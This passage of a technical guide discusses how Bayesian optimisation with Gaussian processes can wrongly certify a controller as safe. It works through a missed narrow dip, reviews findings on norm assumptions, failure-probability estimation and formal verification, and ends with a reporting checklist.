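The probability $1-p$ refers only to the noise in the recorded margins. It is not the share of perturbations that are safe, or the chance that a controller of this kind is safe. In a deterministic simulator, only the limits $B_i$ remain in the formula, so the conclusion is certain if those limits are correct and unsupported if they are too small.

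A second theorem in the same paper certifies the controller if the lowest recorded margin exceeds some $\epsilon$ and the search has made enough queries for the regret bound to guarantee that no margin is more than $\epsilon$ below that lowest one. This is rarely practical because regret bounds are so loose.

### A dip between the queries

Suppose a constant sensor offset $w$ between −1 and 1 gives the margin

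$$\varphi(w) = 0.4 - 0.7\exp\!\left(-\frac{(w-0.7)^2}{2 \times 0.05^2}\right).$$

The margin is 0.40 almost everywhere, but it drops to −0.30 at an offset of 0.7, and the robot falls at offsets between about 0.65 and 0.75. The tester tries offsets of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and measures a margin of 0.40 each time. With a prior mean of 0.4, the Gaussian process predicts 0.40 at every offset, so only the standard deviation depends on the length scale. The table uses the squared-exponential kernel, a signal standard deviation of 0.3 and no noise.

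| Length scale | Prediction at 0.7 | Lowest bound anywhere, multiple 2 | Lowest bound anywhere, multiple 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 ± 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 ± 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.68 |

With a length scale of 0.5, the lowest bound is positive for any multiple of the standard deviation up to 11. The search would stop after five runs and certify a robot that falls at 5 per cent of the allowed offsets. At the bottom of the dip, the true margin is 22 standard deviations below the prediction.

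Fitting the length scale to the data makes the problem worse. Five identical margins look like a flat function, so the log marginal likelihood is 1.2 higher at a length scale of 0.5 than at 0.1, and it keeps rising as the length scale grows. Leave-one-out prediction doesn't reveal the problem either, because the model predicts every omitted margin almost exactly.

Fifty random offsets would have had a 93 per cent chance of including at least one in the dip. Random runs are less likely to find a failure that depends on more variables. If the robot fell only when six variables were all within ranges this narrow, the failing region would fill about one fifty-millionth of the box.

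### Testing the assumptions

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, studied the assumed norm limit in SafeOpt, a method for tuning a machine without trying unsafe settings. SafeOpt uses the same kind of confidence bound, and a setting it wrongly treats as safe corresponds to a perturbation that a tester wrongly certifies. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with a known norm of 10. With a confidence bound of 2 standard deviations, a common choice in practice, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. With a bound computed from the true norm, none did. When they entered a norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting, although the theoretical guarantee allowed at most about 100.

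In another experiment, they drew 100 functions with a norm of 10 and fitted each one to 10,000 random sets of data. With a multiple of 2, the true function left the confidence bounds somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 fits, or 27 per cent. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the bounds failed far more often for some functions than for others. By their description, the data covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the bounds, so some of these errors may have occurred far from any data. A tester has only one function and cannot tell whether it is one for which the bounds often fail.

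Fiedler and colleagues conclude that no known method turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit on the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) therefore estimates the norm from data, with a statistical guarantee that the estimate is high enough. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also proves a safety guarantee for the tuning method that uses such an estimate. These methods improve on guessing, but a feature that left no trace in the data cannot affect the estimate. In the dip example, the smoothest function through the five margins is a constant equal to the prior mean, so its norm relative to that mean is zero.

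The kernel needs the right length scale as well as the right family, because the wrong length scale can make the norm infinite. A bell-shaped dip has a finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel only if its width is more than 0.71 times the length scale. The dip above has a width of 0.05, so with a length scale of 0.5 there is no valid limit $B$. With a length scale of 0.05, its norm is 2.3, and using that as the multiple gives a lowest bound of −0.30, so the theorem correctly gives no certificate.

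If the margin jumps when the robot falls, the theorem does not apply at any length scale, because every function with a finite norm under the squared-exponential or Matérn kernels is continuous. The theorem also assumes a kernel fixed in advance, but most programs refit the length scale during the search.

The theorem assumes noise that averages to zero and has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. Even then, the certificate covers only the average margin. Suppose a push gives a margin of 0.3 in three runs out of four and −0.3 in the fourth. Its average margin is 0.15, so the theorem could certify a push that makes the robot fall a quarter of the time. For a random system, the tester has to either treat the random seed as part of the perturbation or estimate a failure rate for each perturbation.

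**Exact minimisation.** The program must find the lowest value of the bound anywhere in the allowed set. *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition* (Kim, Liu and Chen, 2025) notes that this is often intractable, and proves that the search still converges if it picks the best of a set of random candidates, provided that the number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of queries. This is good enough for choosing queries, where a missed minimum usually wastes one simulation, but in certification a missed minimum can produce a false certificate. If the bound is negative in one hundred-thousandth of the allowed set, 10,000 random candidates will all miss that region about 90 per cent of the time. The final minimisation therefore deserves far more effort than the earlier ones.

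A limit on the slope is easier to justify than one on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues propose a tuning method, LoSBO, whose safety depends only on the largest rate of change $L$ and the largest noise $E$. If the margin at $\delta_i$ was $y_i$, then

$$\varphi(\delta) \ge y_i - E - L\,\|\delta - \delta_i\|.$$

A tester can use the same inequality to certify a region without trusting the Gaussian process. The dip has a maximum slope of about 8.5, so a margin of 0.40 at a tested offset rules out a fall within 0.047 of it. At that margin, 22 evenly spaced offsets cover the whole range. If the margin can change this steeply in each of six variables, the same coverage takes about 113 million runs.

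### The probability of failure

The worst case depends only on which perturbations are allowed, while the probability of failure also depends on how often each one occurs:

$$P = \int \mathbf{1}[\varphi(\delta) < 0]\,\rho(\delta)\,d\delta,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the operational model, the probability density of perturbations in use. In the dip example, if every offset is equally likely, the robot falls 5 per cent of the time. If the offsets follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, it falls about once in 1,900 uses. The worst margin is −0.30 in both cases.

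A Gaussian process can estimate this probability. At each perturbation, it gives a probability of $\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$ that the margin is negative, and the average of these probabilities over the operational model is the expected probability of failure. In the original sensor example, with margins of 0.60 and 0.20 at offsets of −0.5 and 0.5, the average over the five equally likely offsets is about 3 per cent. Averaging needs no further simulations, so it can cover millions of points.

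Moss and colleagues do this for systems that return only pass or fail. They fit the Gaussian process to the log-odds of failure, lay a 500-by-500 grid over two variables, and add up the operational weight of the points where the model predicts failure. They tested the method on a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, but the estimated probability of a miss was only 0.0058, about 100 times lower than the observed rate, because the search targeted misses. Sampling directly from the operational model would have produced about 6 misses in 999 runs, and would take about 17,000 runs to estimate the probability to within 10 per cent.

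This is a large saving, but the accuracy of the estimate is unknown because nobody knows the true probability for the runway detector. On the artificial problem with two squares, where the answer is known, the error after 999 runs was 0.7 per cent, compared with 17 to 27 per cent when the same surrogate used evenly spread or random points. Both systems have only two variables, and the grid would be impractical with ten. The runway detector is also a single component tested one image at a time, rather than a closed loop. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the operational model.

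Later work improves parts of the method. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) derives intervals around the estimated probability, assuming that the simulator's output is a draw from the Gaussian process. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) draws new queries directly from the current estimate of where sampling is most useful, which avoids a separate optimisation for each query. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses the expected probability of failure to choose between designs, and focuses on its order of magnitude when failures are very rare.

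None of this protects against the missed dip. With a length scale of 0.5, the five margins of 0.40 give an expected probability of failure below $10^{-25}$, although the true value is 5 per cent. Random runs drawn from the operational model require no assumption about smoothness. If all $n$ runs pass, the probability of failure is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence, or 1.5 per cent for 200 runs. The search's own queries do not count towards $n$, because they were not drawn at random from the operational model.

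### Proofs from the equations

Formal verification uses the equations of the controller and its surroundings to prove that no allowed perturbation causes a failure. For example, the earlier car corrects a fifth of its drift at each step. If altered steering never shifts it by more than 0.1 metres per step, its drift can never exceed $0.1/(1-0.8) = 0.5$ metres, which is within the limit of 0.6. This proof covers every possible sequence of shifts, including those in any narrow dip, and requires no simulation. For a neural network controller, a verifier usually computes a region that contains every state the system could reach. If the region contains no unsafe states, the controller is safe under those equations. If it does contain one, the result may be inconclusive, because the region usually also includes states the system cannot reach. Ghosh and colleagues note that such methods require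 known system dynamics and become impractical as the number of state variables grows, and Moss and colleagues add that large networks remain a challenge. A Gaussian process can be fitted using only runs, but its certificate depends on assumptions about the untested perturbations that those runs cannot confirm.

### What to report

A reader can judge a search that found no failures only if the tester describes how the search worked. The right-hand column describes the search that missed the dip. It shows that the queries were 0.5 apart, that the multiple had no justification and that nobody had run any random tests.

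| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed set | Variables, units, norm or ranges, and how often the perturbation may change | One constant sensor offset, from −1 to 1 after scaling |
| Safety margin | Formula, threshold and any clipping | Lowest torso height minus the threshold, unclipped |
| Kernel | Family, length scales, prior mean, and whether the program refitted them | Squared exponential, length scale 0.5, prior mean 0.4, signal standard deviation 0.3, all fixed |
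| $\beta$ | Value or formula, with the norm and noise limits behind any claim of safety | $\beta = 4$, a multiple of 2, chosen by convention |
| Queries | Total, including initial runs and repeats | 5, evenly spaced |
| Seeds | Seeds for the search and the simulator, and number of repeated searches | Deterministic simulator, one search |
| Random baseline | Number of runs, their distribution, failures and lowest margin | None |
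| Lowest bound left | Value, location and how the program looked for it | 0.33, near offsets of ±0.78, from a fine grid |
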